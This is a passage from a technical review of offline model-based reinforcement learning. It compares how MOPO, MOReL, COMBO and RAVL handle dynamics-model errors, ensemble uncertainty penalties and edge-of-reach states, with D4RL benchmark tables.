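A pair counts as unknown if disc exceeds a threshold of its mean over the dataset plus β standard deviations. Kidambi and colleagues tuned β in steps of 5, whereas *DT²* (2026), which uses MOReL as a baseline, fixes it at 5. When a rollout crosses the threshold, it ends with a reward well below the worst in the dataset. Otherwise, rollouts can run for 400 or 500 steps, compared with only a few in MBPO, and the optimizer is a policy-gradient method instead of SAC. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the main claim that sets MOReL apart from MOPO, and adds that the threshold and the penalty can be combined.

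Kidambi and colleagues varied the threshold on Hopper, expressing it as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset. In these runs, crossing the threshold ended the rollout without extra negative reward.

| Threshold | Value in the pessimistic model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × largest | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 × largest | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 × largest | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 × largest | 3,543 | 3,596 |
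| 5 × largest | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| no boundary | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The value estimated in the model stays below the true value until the threshold exceeds the largest disagreement in the data. The model overestimates the value by 218 when the threshold is five times that disagreement, and by 846 when there is no threshold. A very tight threshold also hurts, because rollouts that end abruptly make the policy harder to optimize. The best threshold lies in between, and finding it from this table requires the right-hand column, which comes from runs in the real environment. Kidambi and colleagues used such runs to set their hyperparameters, the practice that Fu and colleagues criticized.

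### One rollout under both rules

An invented five-step rollout shows how the two rules differ. The policy makes a risky leap at step 3 and then runs faster. MOPO uses λ = 1, and MOReL uses a threshold of 2 and a final reward of −10. The example omits discounting for simplicity.

| Step | Predicted reward | Largest predicted noise | Largest pairwise difference | Reward under MOPO | Reward under MOReL |
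|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −10, rollout ends |
| 4 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 8.6 | – |
| 5 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 8.7 | – |
| Total | 34 | | | 29.6 | 0 |

Suppose the alternative is to keep running at the old pace, with a reward of 5 and a predicted noise of 0.2 at each step. MOPO scores this alternative at 24 and MOReL scores it at 25, so only MOPO chooses the leap. If the model is right about the leap, MOPO earns 9 more than it would have at the old pace. If the figure instead falls at step 3 and earns nothing more, MOPO gets 10 instead of 25. Both choices depend on the settings. MOPO would also reject the leap if λ were above about 2.6, and MOReL would accept it if the threshold were 2.5 or higher.

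Yu and colleagues see the graded penalty as an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. That argument fits long rollouts better than the ones MOPO used. On four of the 12 D4RL datasets, its rollouts lasted one step, so any reward for returning to familiar states had to come through the Q-function.

The two rules also use different columns of the table. If the members predicted very different landings at step 3 but each predicted little noise, MOPO would deduct almost nothing and MOReL would still end the rollout. If they agreed on the landing but all predicted a lot of noise, MOPO would penalize the step and MOReL would let the rollout continue. If they agreed on a wrong landing and predicted little noise, both methods would accept the leap without reducing its predicted reward.

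### Benchmark scores

The table gives normalized D4RL scores. The MBPO and MOPO columns are from Yu and colleagues, and the MOReL column is from Kidambi and colleagues.

| Dataset | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 30.7 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 28.3 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
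| Hopper random | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
| Hopper medium | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Walker2d random | 8.6 | 13.6 | 37.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 12.7 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 22.2 | 39.0 | 49.8 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |
| Average | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 |

MOPO beats MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets, though some of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. MOReL has a much higher average than MOPO, but this is weak evidence about whether a hard boundary is better than a graded penalty, because the two methods also differ in optimizer and rollout length. They also used different data. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that MOReL's scores come from a later release of D4RL,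 which contains better-performing behaviour.

Settings alone can account for a gap of this size. Lu and colleagues reran MOPO and got an average of 34.2. They then tuned λ, the type of penalty, the rollout length and the number of networks separately for each dataset, which raised the average to 65.2. The best settings included rollouts as long as 47 steps and λ as high as 39. MOPO's noise penalty worked best on three datasets. On the other nine, the best penalty was the ensemble's total standard deviation or variance, both of which combine noise with disagreement.

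### What a perfect error estimate would add

Yu and colleagues also built two tasks that the recorded behaviour does not solve. In one, the data show HalfCheetah running, but the new reward is for jumping as well. MOPO averaged 4,017, while the best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. In the other, the data show Ant running straight ahead, but the reward is for running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO averaged 2,531, and the best recorded run scored 2,312. At 60 degrees MOPO averaged 841, less than half the score of the best recorded run, and at 90 degrees its return was negative.

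They compared penalties on these tasks and two D4RL datasets. The disagreement penalty was the largest distance between a member's prediction and the ensemble mean. The true-error penalty was the distance between the model's prediction and the simulator's next state, which an offline agent could not compute. The entries are average returns, with standard deviations across runs.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | HalfCheetah jump | Ant at 30° |
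|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Predicted noise (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |

On the two new tasks, MOPO failed without a penalty and succeeded with either practical one, and predicted noise did somewhat better than disagreement. These results are weaker evidence about exploitation than they seem, because MOPO's rollouts on both tasks used uniformly random actions, which worked better than the policy's own. The policy therefore could not steer the rollouts toward the model's errors.

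Yu and colleagues interpret the true-error row as a sign that their estimate is nearly as good as a perfect one. The jumping task supports this, since MOPO did slightly better there with its own estimate than with the true error, but HalfCheetah medium-replay does not. On that task, penalizing the true error raised the return by 575 over no penalty, while penalizing disagreement raised it by 40 and penalizing predicted noise lowered it by 3. The two practical penalties made results more consistent from run to run but produced almost none of the improvement that the true error did. Yu and colleagues could compute the true error for only two of the four tasks, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

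The true-error penalty also does not set a strict upper limit on performance. It penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether they raise or lower the predicted return and whether they are harmless or disastrous. A penalty based on G itself would distinguish these cases. This limitation of the true-error penalty may explain how an imperfect estimate outperformed it on the jumping task.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows the trade-off that λ controls. It used a MOPO-style penalty to train a policy for a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. Without the penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward and visited more uncertain states. A larger λ narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward but also lowered the imagined reward, so a narrower gap does not necessarily mean a better policy.

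### Where the proofs stop applying

MOPO's equation for Ĵ(π) − J(π) holds for any model, and the bound on G requires only bounded rewards. But the proof no longer applies to the implemented algorithm once the members' predicted noise replaces u, because nothing guarantees that this noise is at least as large as the model's error. The condition fails when the members share an error and predict little noise. Tuning λ also departs from the theorem, which sets λ at 99 when r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99. At that value, a u of just 0.01 would cancel almost all of the largest reward a step can bring. MOPO's λ of 0.5 to 5 multiplies a quantity in different units and isn't derived from the theorem.

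MOReL's theorem and program differ in how they divide state-action pairs into known and unknown. The theorem assumes a guarantee that the model's error on known pairs is below α, while the program uses a threshold on ensemble disagreement. The program therefore marks a pair as known when all four networks share an error, however large. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL, but it changes the definition of a known pair to one that is easier to construct.

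Better uncertainty estimates would not fully close the gap on these benchmarks, because total variation distance is the wrong measure for them. The simulators are deterministic, so the true next state is a single point. A network that predicts a bell curve gives any single point a probability of zero, which puts the total variation distance at its maximum however small the prediction error is. If the definitions were applied literally, MOPO's u would have to be at its maximum everywhere, and MOReL would mark every state-action pair as unknown. Kidambi and colleagues show that α shrinks as the dataset grows, but their proof relies on counts of how often each pair recurs in the data, and a HalfCheetah state of 17 real numbers almost never recurs.

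Yu and colleagues offer an alternative, the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the predicted state is from the true one. Using it requires assuming a limit on how fast the true value can change between nearby states, which they concede is generally impossible to verify. The assumption would be a poor one near a fall, where a small difference in posture separates a long run from a crash. For deterministic predictions, the Wasserstein distance equals the error used in the true-error row of the table. The runs in that row therefore came closest to meeting the theorem's condition, but they relied on the simulator for the true error.

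MOPO's theorem also assumes that the optimizer finds the best policy for complete runs in the penalized model. The implementation stops each rollout after one or five steps and uses the Q-function to estimate the return from later steps. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) identified this gap in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found that it can make training fail even with the true dynamics. Because no proof covers the implementations, the case for either penalty depends on how well it tracks model error in practice. Lu and colleagues measured a clear but imperfect correlation between the two.

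## Do penalties detect the errors that exploiting policies find?

Testing a penalty on held-out data shows little about how well it works where an optimizer is likely to search, so Lu and colleagues tested penalties on rollouts from policies that had already exploited their models.

### Replaying imagined rollouts in the simulator

They first trained policies inside the model for 500 iterations without any penalty, using four random seeds. They compared each policy's return in the model with its return in the real environment, and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then ran these policies in the model and recorded six measures of uncertainty at every step.

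Next, Lu and colleagues loaded the imagined states and actions into MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind D4RL's running tasks, to compute the true next states. The model's error at each step is the squared difference between the true and predicted next states. Each comparison starts from the imagined state, so it doesn't include errors from earlier steps. Some imagined states may be physically impossible, but the simulator could process almost all of them. To handle the rest, Lu and colleagues limited every coordinate to between −10 and 10.

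For comparison, they also trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured the models' errors on datasets that other policies had produced for the same task. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true error, averaged over datasets.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
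|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation here is the total spread, which combines the members' noise estimates with the disagreement between their means. The log-likelihood variance measures how much the members differ on the likelihood of a next state drawn from one of them. The leave-one-out divergence compares one member's predicted distribution with the combined distribution of the others. Lu and colleagues suspect that the last two did badly because they depend heavily on the exact shape of each member's distribution.

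A rank correlation of 1 means a larger penalty always goes with a larger error, and 0 means the two orderings are unrelated. If penalty and error were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.82 would mean that the step with the larger penalty also has the larger error in about 81 percent of random pairs. A correlation of 0.61 would reduce this to about 72 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

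On HalfCheetah, the four better measures all became less reliable on exploiting policies, and Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties need more work to catch this kind of error. The measures stayed reliable on Hopper, and the cause of the difference is unclear. Correlations also depend on how widely the errors vary within a sample, so part of the drop on HalfCheetah could come from the mix of errors rather than worse detection.

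Adding networks raised the correlation in some settings and lowered it in others, depending on the task, the data and the measure, so larger ensembles did not reliably detect errors better. Measures that take a maximum also tend to grow as networks are added, so a penalty weight λ tuned for seven networks may be wrong for twelve.

### Catching the worst errors

Within a single rollout, errors came in spikes rather than building up smoothly, and predictions could become accurate again after a spike. Some spikes were at states and actions close to the training data, and some predictions far from the data were accurate. This counts against ending a rollout at its first uncertain step, as MOReL does. Lu and colleagues suggest penalizing the bad steps and letting the rollout continue.

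A penalty that handles spikes well should single out the few worst steps. To test this, Lu and colleagues labelled the steps with the largest 10, 5 or 1 percent of errors and measured how well each penalty detected them. The results for ensemble standard deviation, averaged over HalfCheetah and Hopper, were as follows.

| Steps to detect | Area under the curve | Average precision | Average precision of random guessing |
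|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Worst 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Worst 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a random bad step has a higher penalty than a random other step. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.93 is high. *Precision* is the share of flagged steps that are bad, and *average precision* averages it over thresholds from strict to lenient. The area under the curve and average precision move in opposite directions in the table because average precision also depends on how rare the bad steps are.

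Suppose a model generates 10,000 steps, of which 100 are in the worst 1 percent. A threshold that catches 80 of those 100 and flags only 5 percent of the other 9,900 raises 495 false alarms. Only about 14 percent of the 575 flagged steps are among the worst. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the bad steps.

An agent trained offline loses some reward to a false alarm, because the penalty steers it away from behaviour that would have worked. The figure of 0.25 overstates this loss, because when the target is the worst 1 percent of steps, a flagged step that is only in the worst 2 percent counts as a false alarm. Misses are more dangerous, because a policy that finds one overrated step with a low penalty can return to it in every rollout, so a failure that is rare in the test can become common in training.

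The same penalties were worse at detecting distance from the training data, with an area under the curve of 0.79 for the most distant 10 percent of steps. This is partly an advantage, because a penalty that ignores distance lets the agent use accurate predictions far from that data. *SUMO* (2024), which proposes a search-based replacement for ensemble measures, likewise judges an estimator by whether it is high for large dynamics errors and low for small ones.

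A penalty that ranks errors correctly can also fail because it is the wrong size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found this problem in a released model of a four-legged robot with an ensemble of five predictors. At 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error, but only 4.6 percent of true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated normal distribution. One cause was that the program fed the average prediction back to all five members at each step, which kept them from drifting apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, that share rose to 33 percent. A larger λ can correct a penalty that is too small by a constant factor, but not one that falls further behind the error as the rollout gets longer. Singh used recorded trajectories from one robot with one gait and trained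 no policy, so the effect on a trained policy is unknown.

### Policies trained against the penalty

The main limit of the replay test is that the policies were trained without any penalty on uncertainty. Training with a penalty would favour policies that exploit the errors the penalty misses.

Suppose a model overrates 100 behaviours equally, and the penalty is high for 90 of them and low for 10. Policies trained without the penalty settle on these behaviours at random, so the penalty detects 90 percent of exploitation in a replay test. A policy trained on the same model with the same penalty settles on one of the 10 low-penalty behaviours, so the penalty doesn't detect its exploitation.

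Three experiments described earlier come closer to the missing test because they optimized against a penalty. With a tight enough threshold, the model's value estimates for MOReL's policies on Hopper were too low. This is encouraging, but ending rollouts early lowers the total value in the model, which could hide overestimates at individual steps. In the MOPO tests by Yu and colleagues, penalizing disagreement helped much less on HalfCheetah medium-replay than penalizing the true error, so disagreement seems to have missed errors that hurt performance. However, they compared only returns, not the errors each policy found. Spieler and Behnke measured error detection for Q-functions and found it was worse for the planner that penalized disagreement, though that planner also searched differently.

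Ensemble disagreement can also fail to track error when actions are random rather than chosen by an optimizer. Vakalis found a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error near the training data but only 0.03 under random actions. To test directly whether penalties detect the errors that policies exploit, one could train policies against each penalty at several values of λ, replay their rollouts in the simulator, and measure how much overestimation remains where the penalty is low.

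### How much depends on tuning

Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's average D4RL score from 34.2 to 65.2 using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next ones. The search covered the six measures, ensembles of up to 15 networks, rollouts of up to 50 steps and a wide range of λ. Each dataset took about 200 hours on one graphics card.

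The search almost certainly used returns from the real environment, which an offline user does not have. Lu and colleagues never state which score it maximized, but their conclusion mentions the prospect of methods that could assess an agent "without querying the environment", which implies that theirs did query it. The 65.2 is therefore best read as what the penalties can achieve with good settings, not what a user with only a dataset should expect.

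They also tried more restricted choices, which all used ten networks and the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty. The program adjusted λ during training to keep the weighted penalty near a fixed target, so nobody had to choose λ for each dataset.

| Choice of settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPO's own settings | 34.2 |
| One setting for all 12 datasets, with 20-step rollouts | 49.0 |
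| The better of two settings for each dataset | 57.8 |
| Full search for each dataset | 65.2 |

Using a single setting for all datasets produced about half the improvement. This result is the most relevant to offline use, although Lu and colleagues chose the setting after studying true errors on HalfCheetah and Hopper, with Walker2d held out. Even choosing between two settings requires some way to compare the resulting policies.

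λ remains hard to set. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* avoids a single choice by training a set of offline policies that trade predicted return against uncertainty in different ways. Once the agent can act in the environment, it selects among them according to the state it is in. That doesn't help an agent that must commit to one policy before it is deployed.

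### COMBO: pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argue in *COMBO* that neural networks' uncertainty estimates are too unreliable to base a method on, especially when the agent must move far from its data. They tested this on MOPO's jumping and angled-running tasks by fitting a straight line between MOPO's noise penalty and the model's true error. The penalty predicted the error poorly.

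This is narrow evidence for a broad claim. The test covered only the members' predicted noise, so it doesn't show how well disagreement would have performed. It also judged the penalty by its linear fit to error, which is a demanding standard because a penalty can fit a line poorly and still rank errors usefully. In Lu and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah data from other policies, the same noise penalty had a linear correlation of only 0.55 with error but a rank correlation of 0.78.

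COMBO's alternative extends conservative Q-learning to imagined data. The program generates rollouts in the dynamics model and trains the Q-function to minimize

β · (average Q on imagined steps − average Q on recorded steps) + ½ · average squared Bellman error

The first term, weighted by β, lowers the Q-values of states and actions that the policy reaches in the model and raises the Q-values of those in the dataset. The second term is the usual Bellman update, applied to a mixture of recorded and model-generated steps.

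COMBO thus lowers its value estimates for all imagined steps, whether or not the ensemble members agree on them. This penalizes errors that the members share, but it penalizes accurate steps too. The size of the penalty does not depend on the size of the error, so a large enough overestimate can outweigh it. The paper's guarantee that COMBO will do nearly as well as the behaviour in the data, or better, still contains a term for the model's error.

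COMBO did better than the penalty methods on tasks that the recorded behaviour does not solve. In the third task in the table, a robot arm must learn to close a door from data produced by policies trained to open it.

| Task | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah jump (return) | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| Ant at 30° (return) | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
| Closing a door (success rate) | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

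Yu and colleagues suggest that poor uncertainty estimates may be the main reason for these gaps. Lu and colleagues' tuning results suggest that MOPO may simply have had the wrong settings. On Hopper medium-expert, tuning raised its score from 24.9 to 105.8, and the best setting used the same noise penalty that had performed poorly in COMBO's regression. Tuning raised λ to 39 and also changed the rollout length and the number of networks. Across the 12 datasets, the tuned version averaged 65.2 and COMBO averaged 66.8, or 64.1 in the figures that Lu and colleagues quote. COMBO used a later release of the data, with better behaviour on Hopper.

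The reply shows that the estimates can be good enough with the right settings, but not that an offline user could find those settings. COMBO chose its settings without using real returns, by trying a few candidates for each task and keeping the one with the lowest value of the term that β multiplies. It is therefore fairer to compare COMBO with the single-setting score of 49.0, which it beats by a wide margin. Lu and colleagues also did not rerun the jumping, angle or door tasks, which are the hardest tests of the estimates.

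Tuning the penalty was not enough on D4RL's robotic-hand tasks either. With expert data, the method with the tuned penalty scored 50.6 on twirling a pen and 23.3 on hammering a nail, while CQL scored 107.0 and 86.7. Lu and colleagues suspect that the dynamics models failed to capture the sparse rewards. Undocumented programming choices complicate all such comparisons. For example, Lu and colleagues found that MOReL's published code has no HALT state and uses a hand-written reward function instead of a learned one.

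### One calibrated model in place of an ensemble

Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, keep MOPO's penalty but question whether it needs an ensemble. Their *autoregressive* model predicts the next state one number at a time, using the earlier numbers to predict each new one, so it can learn that some numbers must be consistent with each other, such as a joint's angle and its speed. The penalty is the model's predicted standard deviation.

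They tested it on Hopper against an ensemble and against a single ordinary network. The entries are normalized scores averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Ensemble | Single ordinary network | Single autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.0 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| Medium | 14.1 | 33.1 | 67.0 |
| Medium-replay | 29.0 | 33.2 | 70.6 |
| Medium-expert | 32.1 | – | 64.2 |

Benechehab and colleagues credit calibration, meaning that the predicted spread matches the size of the actual errors. On the medium dataset, a calibration statistic (0 is perfect) was 0.06 for the autoregressive model and 0.23 for the ensemble. The ensemble's predicted spread was too wide, so the true values bunched near the middle of its predictions. Better calibration went with higher scores on the medium and medium-replay datasets, but on the random dataset the ensemble was the worst calibrated and scored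 highest.

The ensemble in this comparison was weak. On Hopper, MOPO's original ensemble scored 67.5 on the medium-replay dataset, and MOReL's scored over 90 on every dataset except random. Benechehab and colleagues also reported the best policy from each run, chosen by its real return. This is a fair way to compare models, but real returns are unavailable offline. The result shows that an ensemble is not necessary on Hopper, but it is much weaker evidence that ensembles are worse.

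Benechehab and colleagues measured calibration on held-out steps from the same dataset, not on the states their trained policies reached, so their results leave exploitation mostly untested. Their autoregressive model is a single network, so it has no ensemble disagreement to show where data is missing. Its predicted spread is also unconstrained far from the data, where Chua and colleagues had seen such estimates collapse. Over longer rollouts, its predictions were often worse than the ensemble's. On the random dataset, it explained 50 percent of the variation ten steps ahead, while the ensemble explained 94 percent.

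### Repairing the model with outside judgements

Adding networks trained on the same data cannot reveal an error that the data lead them all to make, but a person watching the rollout might notice it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two imagined movements looks more realistic and using their answers to correct the dynamics model. For example, if a model of a maze lets the agent pass through a wall, a person asked which run is more realistic should reject the shortcut, even though they might prefer it if asked which run is better.

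The method scores each run by its log-likelihood ℓ, the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to its steps. The predicted chance that a person prefers run A to run B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Training fits these probabilities to the answers, which makes the runs judged realistic more likely under the model. Each answer carries little information about the dynamics model. With randomly chosen questions, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million answers to match training on 1,000 real steps. RENEW's questions are therefore mainly about states where the predictions of an ensemble of three models differ.

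In the main repair test, each ensemble member first learned a maze from 500 recorded steps and was then corrected using 1,600 answers. On 10 × 10 mazes, accuracy rose from 87.6 percent to 93.2 percent with random questions and to 97.2 percent with RENEW, which chooses questions by disagreement. On 20 × 20 mazes, it rose from 87.9 percent to 93.2 percent with random questions and to 94.9 percent with RENEW. RENEW also protected earlier learning on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where it reduced the model's error while random questions increased it.

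A program with access to the true dynamics gave every answer in place of a person, by checking which prediction was closer to the truth, so human judgements would be noisier. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement but trained no policy in the repaired models, so they did not test whether an optimizer could still exploit the remaining errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, so repair may reduce it but is unlikely to eliminate it.

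RENEW gets its answers from outside the ensemble, but it uses the ensemble's disagreement to choose its questions. If all three models wrongly predict that the agent can pass through the same wall, their disagreement there is low and RENEW will seldom ask about it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues justify relying on disagreement by saying that exploitation is concentrated where epistemic uncertainty is high, and cite MOPO and MOReL, which were built on that assumption. Their own results on continuous tasks give some reason to doubt it. With 100,000 answers and two candidates per question, the mean squared error on Acrobot was 15.1 with random questions and 18.6 with RENEW. They attribute this partly to disagreement being a noisier guide to error in continuous spaces, and the running tasks and robots for which MOPO and MOReL were designed are also continuous.

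## Training with the true dynamics and training without pessimism

The justification for MOPO and MOReL is based on the assumption that training fails because the optimizer exploits errors in the dynamics model. If that were the only cause, a more accurate model would need a smaller penalty and a perfect model would need none. Sims and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a perfect model.

### Replacing the learned model with the simulator

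In this test, agents were trained with the usual procedure, in which short branched rollouts start from recorded states, but every next state and reward came from the simulator. This left no model errors for the optimizer to exploit. The penalties were also zero, because the simulator predicts no noise and there is no ensemble whose members could disagree. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE (a later method that penalizes disagreement over Bellman targets) therefore become the same algorithm in this test.

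Sims and colleagues first compared the scores from training with the true dynamics to MOPO's scores. In the latest version of the paper, they compare the same scores to MOBILE's, which are higher than MOPO's on most datasets.

| Dataset | MOPO, learned model | MOBILE, learned model | True dynamics, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 73.0 | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 72.1 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
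| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 90.8 | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 62.8 | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.5 | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 81.6 | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 84.1 | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 85.6 | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 112.9 | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The MOPO scores are much higher than the original ones because they come from a later, tuned version. On Walker2d, training with the true dynamics cut the score by more than 90 percent on all three datasets. On HalfCheetah, the score barely changed on two datasets. On medium-expert, it was 6 points lower than MOPO's and 23 lower than MOBILE's, with a standard deviation of 17.6 between runs.

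Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model with the simulator on Walker2d medium-expert. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though they retuned λ.

### Edge-of-reach states

The only remaining difference from ordinary online training was that rollouts stopped after a few steps. Sims and colleagues traced the failure to *edge-of-reach* states, which some policy can reach at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier.

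Suppose the recorded data cover positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, the agent moves at most one position per step, and rollouts last five steps. An agent that starts at 10 can reach position 14 on its fourth step and position 15 on its fifth, but the rollout then ends, so it never takes an action at 15. In the training data, position 15 therefore appears as a next state but never as a starting state.

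The Bellman update for the step from 14 to 15 still needs a Q-value at 15. Nothing in training corrects that value, because an update changes the estimate only where a step begins. Suppose every true value is 0, but the network happens to estimate the value at 15 as 100. With γ = 0.99, the estimate at 14 rises to 99, and the estimate at 10, five steps back, rises to about 95. The policy then moves toward 15. Raising the estimate at 14 may also raise the one at 15, because a neural network generalizes between similar inputs, and this raises the next target.

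This is the same problem as the overrated lunge, but with states instead of actions. A dynamics model lets the agent try new actions, but short rollouts end at states where it can't try any.

Sims and colleagues tested the explanation in a two-dimensional world where the state is a point and each action moves it by a chosen amount. The agent trained on the true dynamics, with rollouts that started inside a small square and lasted 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode. Returns improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to move toward states it had never acted from, and after about 160 rounds its performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward.

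They then repeated the training but replaced the Q-values at edge-of-reach states with the correct ones. This affected only 0.4 percent of the states in training, but it solved the problem completely. Because nothing else changed, the result is strong evidence for the mechanism, at least in this small environment.

The evidence from D4RL is less direct. With a learned model and no penalty, Q-values on Walker2d medium-expert grew beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step, but the average reward in the model's rollouts was 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. The averages were also close on HalfCheetah medium (4.89 in the model and 5.01 under the true dynamics) and Hopper medium-replay (2.37 and 2.44). Inflated reward predictions therefore cannot explain the growth, which could instead come from an unchecked loop in the Bellman updates.

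### What the collapse leaves open

These experiments establish a second cause of failure, unrelated to model error. They also weaken some of the evidence for penalties, because a disagreement penalty that raises a D4RL score may do so by keeping the agent away from edge-of-reach states. These states tend to lie far from the data, where disagreement is also high.

Sims and colleagues go further and argue that existing penalties mainly work in this accidental way. They support this with the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance across an ensemble of Q-functions, which is high at edge-of-reach states. The correlation was 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. Correlations of this size show some overlap, but they don't establish how much of the penalties' benefit comes from each effect.

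The collapse also does not show that exploitation is absent where models are less accurate. Rollouts of one to five steps from recorded states give an optimizer little room to find errors, and Sims and colleagues note that models for these benchmarks are very accurate over such distances. Longer rollouts give it more room, as in the MOReL experiment on Hopper, where the model overestimated the policy's value once the boundary was removed. Exploitation could also go undetected in the average rewards if the model predicts a plausible reward but puts the agent in a better state than it would really reach.

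The experiment's result applies to penalty methods that use short rollouts and Bellman updates, so the claim that it shows every penalty method fails is also too broad. MOReL's implementation uses much longer rollouts and a different kind of optimizer. With the true dynamics, it would be close to ordinary training in a simulator, and there is no obvious reason for it to collapse.

A practitioner with a perfect model would not use five-step rollouts. The more realistic danger is that ensemble disagreement gradually shrinks as models improve, and the penalty based on it stops hiding the edge-of-reach problem before anyone lengthens the rollouts.

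### RAVL: pessimism about values

To repair the problem directly, Sims and colleagues remove the penalty on the dynamics model and apply pessimism to the Q-function. Their method, *Reach-Aware Value Learning* (RAVL), trains an ensemble of Q-functions and uses the lowest estimate in each target:

target = r + γ · minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

RAVL uses ten Q-functions on every D4RL locomotion dataset except Hopper medium-expert, which needs 30, and adds a training term that keeps them diverse. At a state where many rollout steps begin, the Q-functions should agree, so taking their minimum should lower the value estimate only slightly. At an edge-of-reach state, nothing trains them to agree, so the minimum should be low. In the two-dimensional world, the ensemble's variance was much higher at edge-of-reach states, and RAVL performed almost as well as the repair that used correct values.

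Taking the minimum restricts the policy less in RAVL than it would with recorded data alone. The rollouts come from the current policy or a recent one, so the actions used to compute the targets resemble the actions in the training data. RAVL therefore mainly penalizes unfamiliar states and leaves the policy free to choose actions unlike the recorded ones.

With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76.4 and 109.3 on all nine datasets in the table. With learned dynamics, it averaged 77.3 across the 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. So a method with no dynamics penalty can nearly match one of the best methods that has one. This is better evidence that edge-of-reach errors matter a great deal on D4RL than the correlations are.

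The result did not fully carry over to tasks where the agent sees only camera images. For these tasks, Sims and colleagues kept a penalty on disagreement between dynamics models because it improved performance. RAVL averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the method it modifies, a small difference given the variation between runs. Models that predict from images are probably less accurate, so both kinds of error may matter here.

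RAVL still depends on disagreement, now between Q-functions. If all ten overrate the same edge-of-reach state, their minimum is too high as well.

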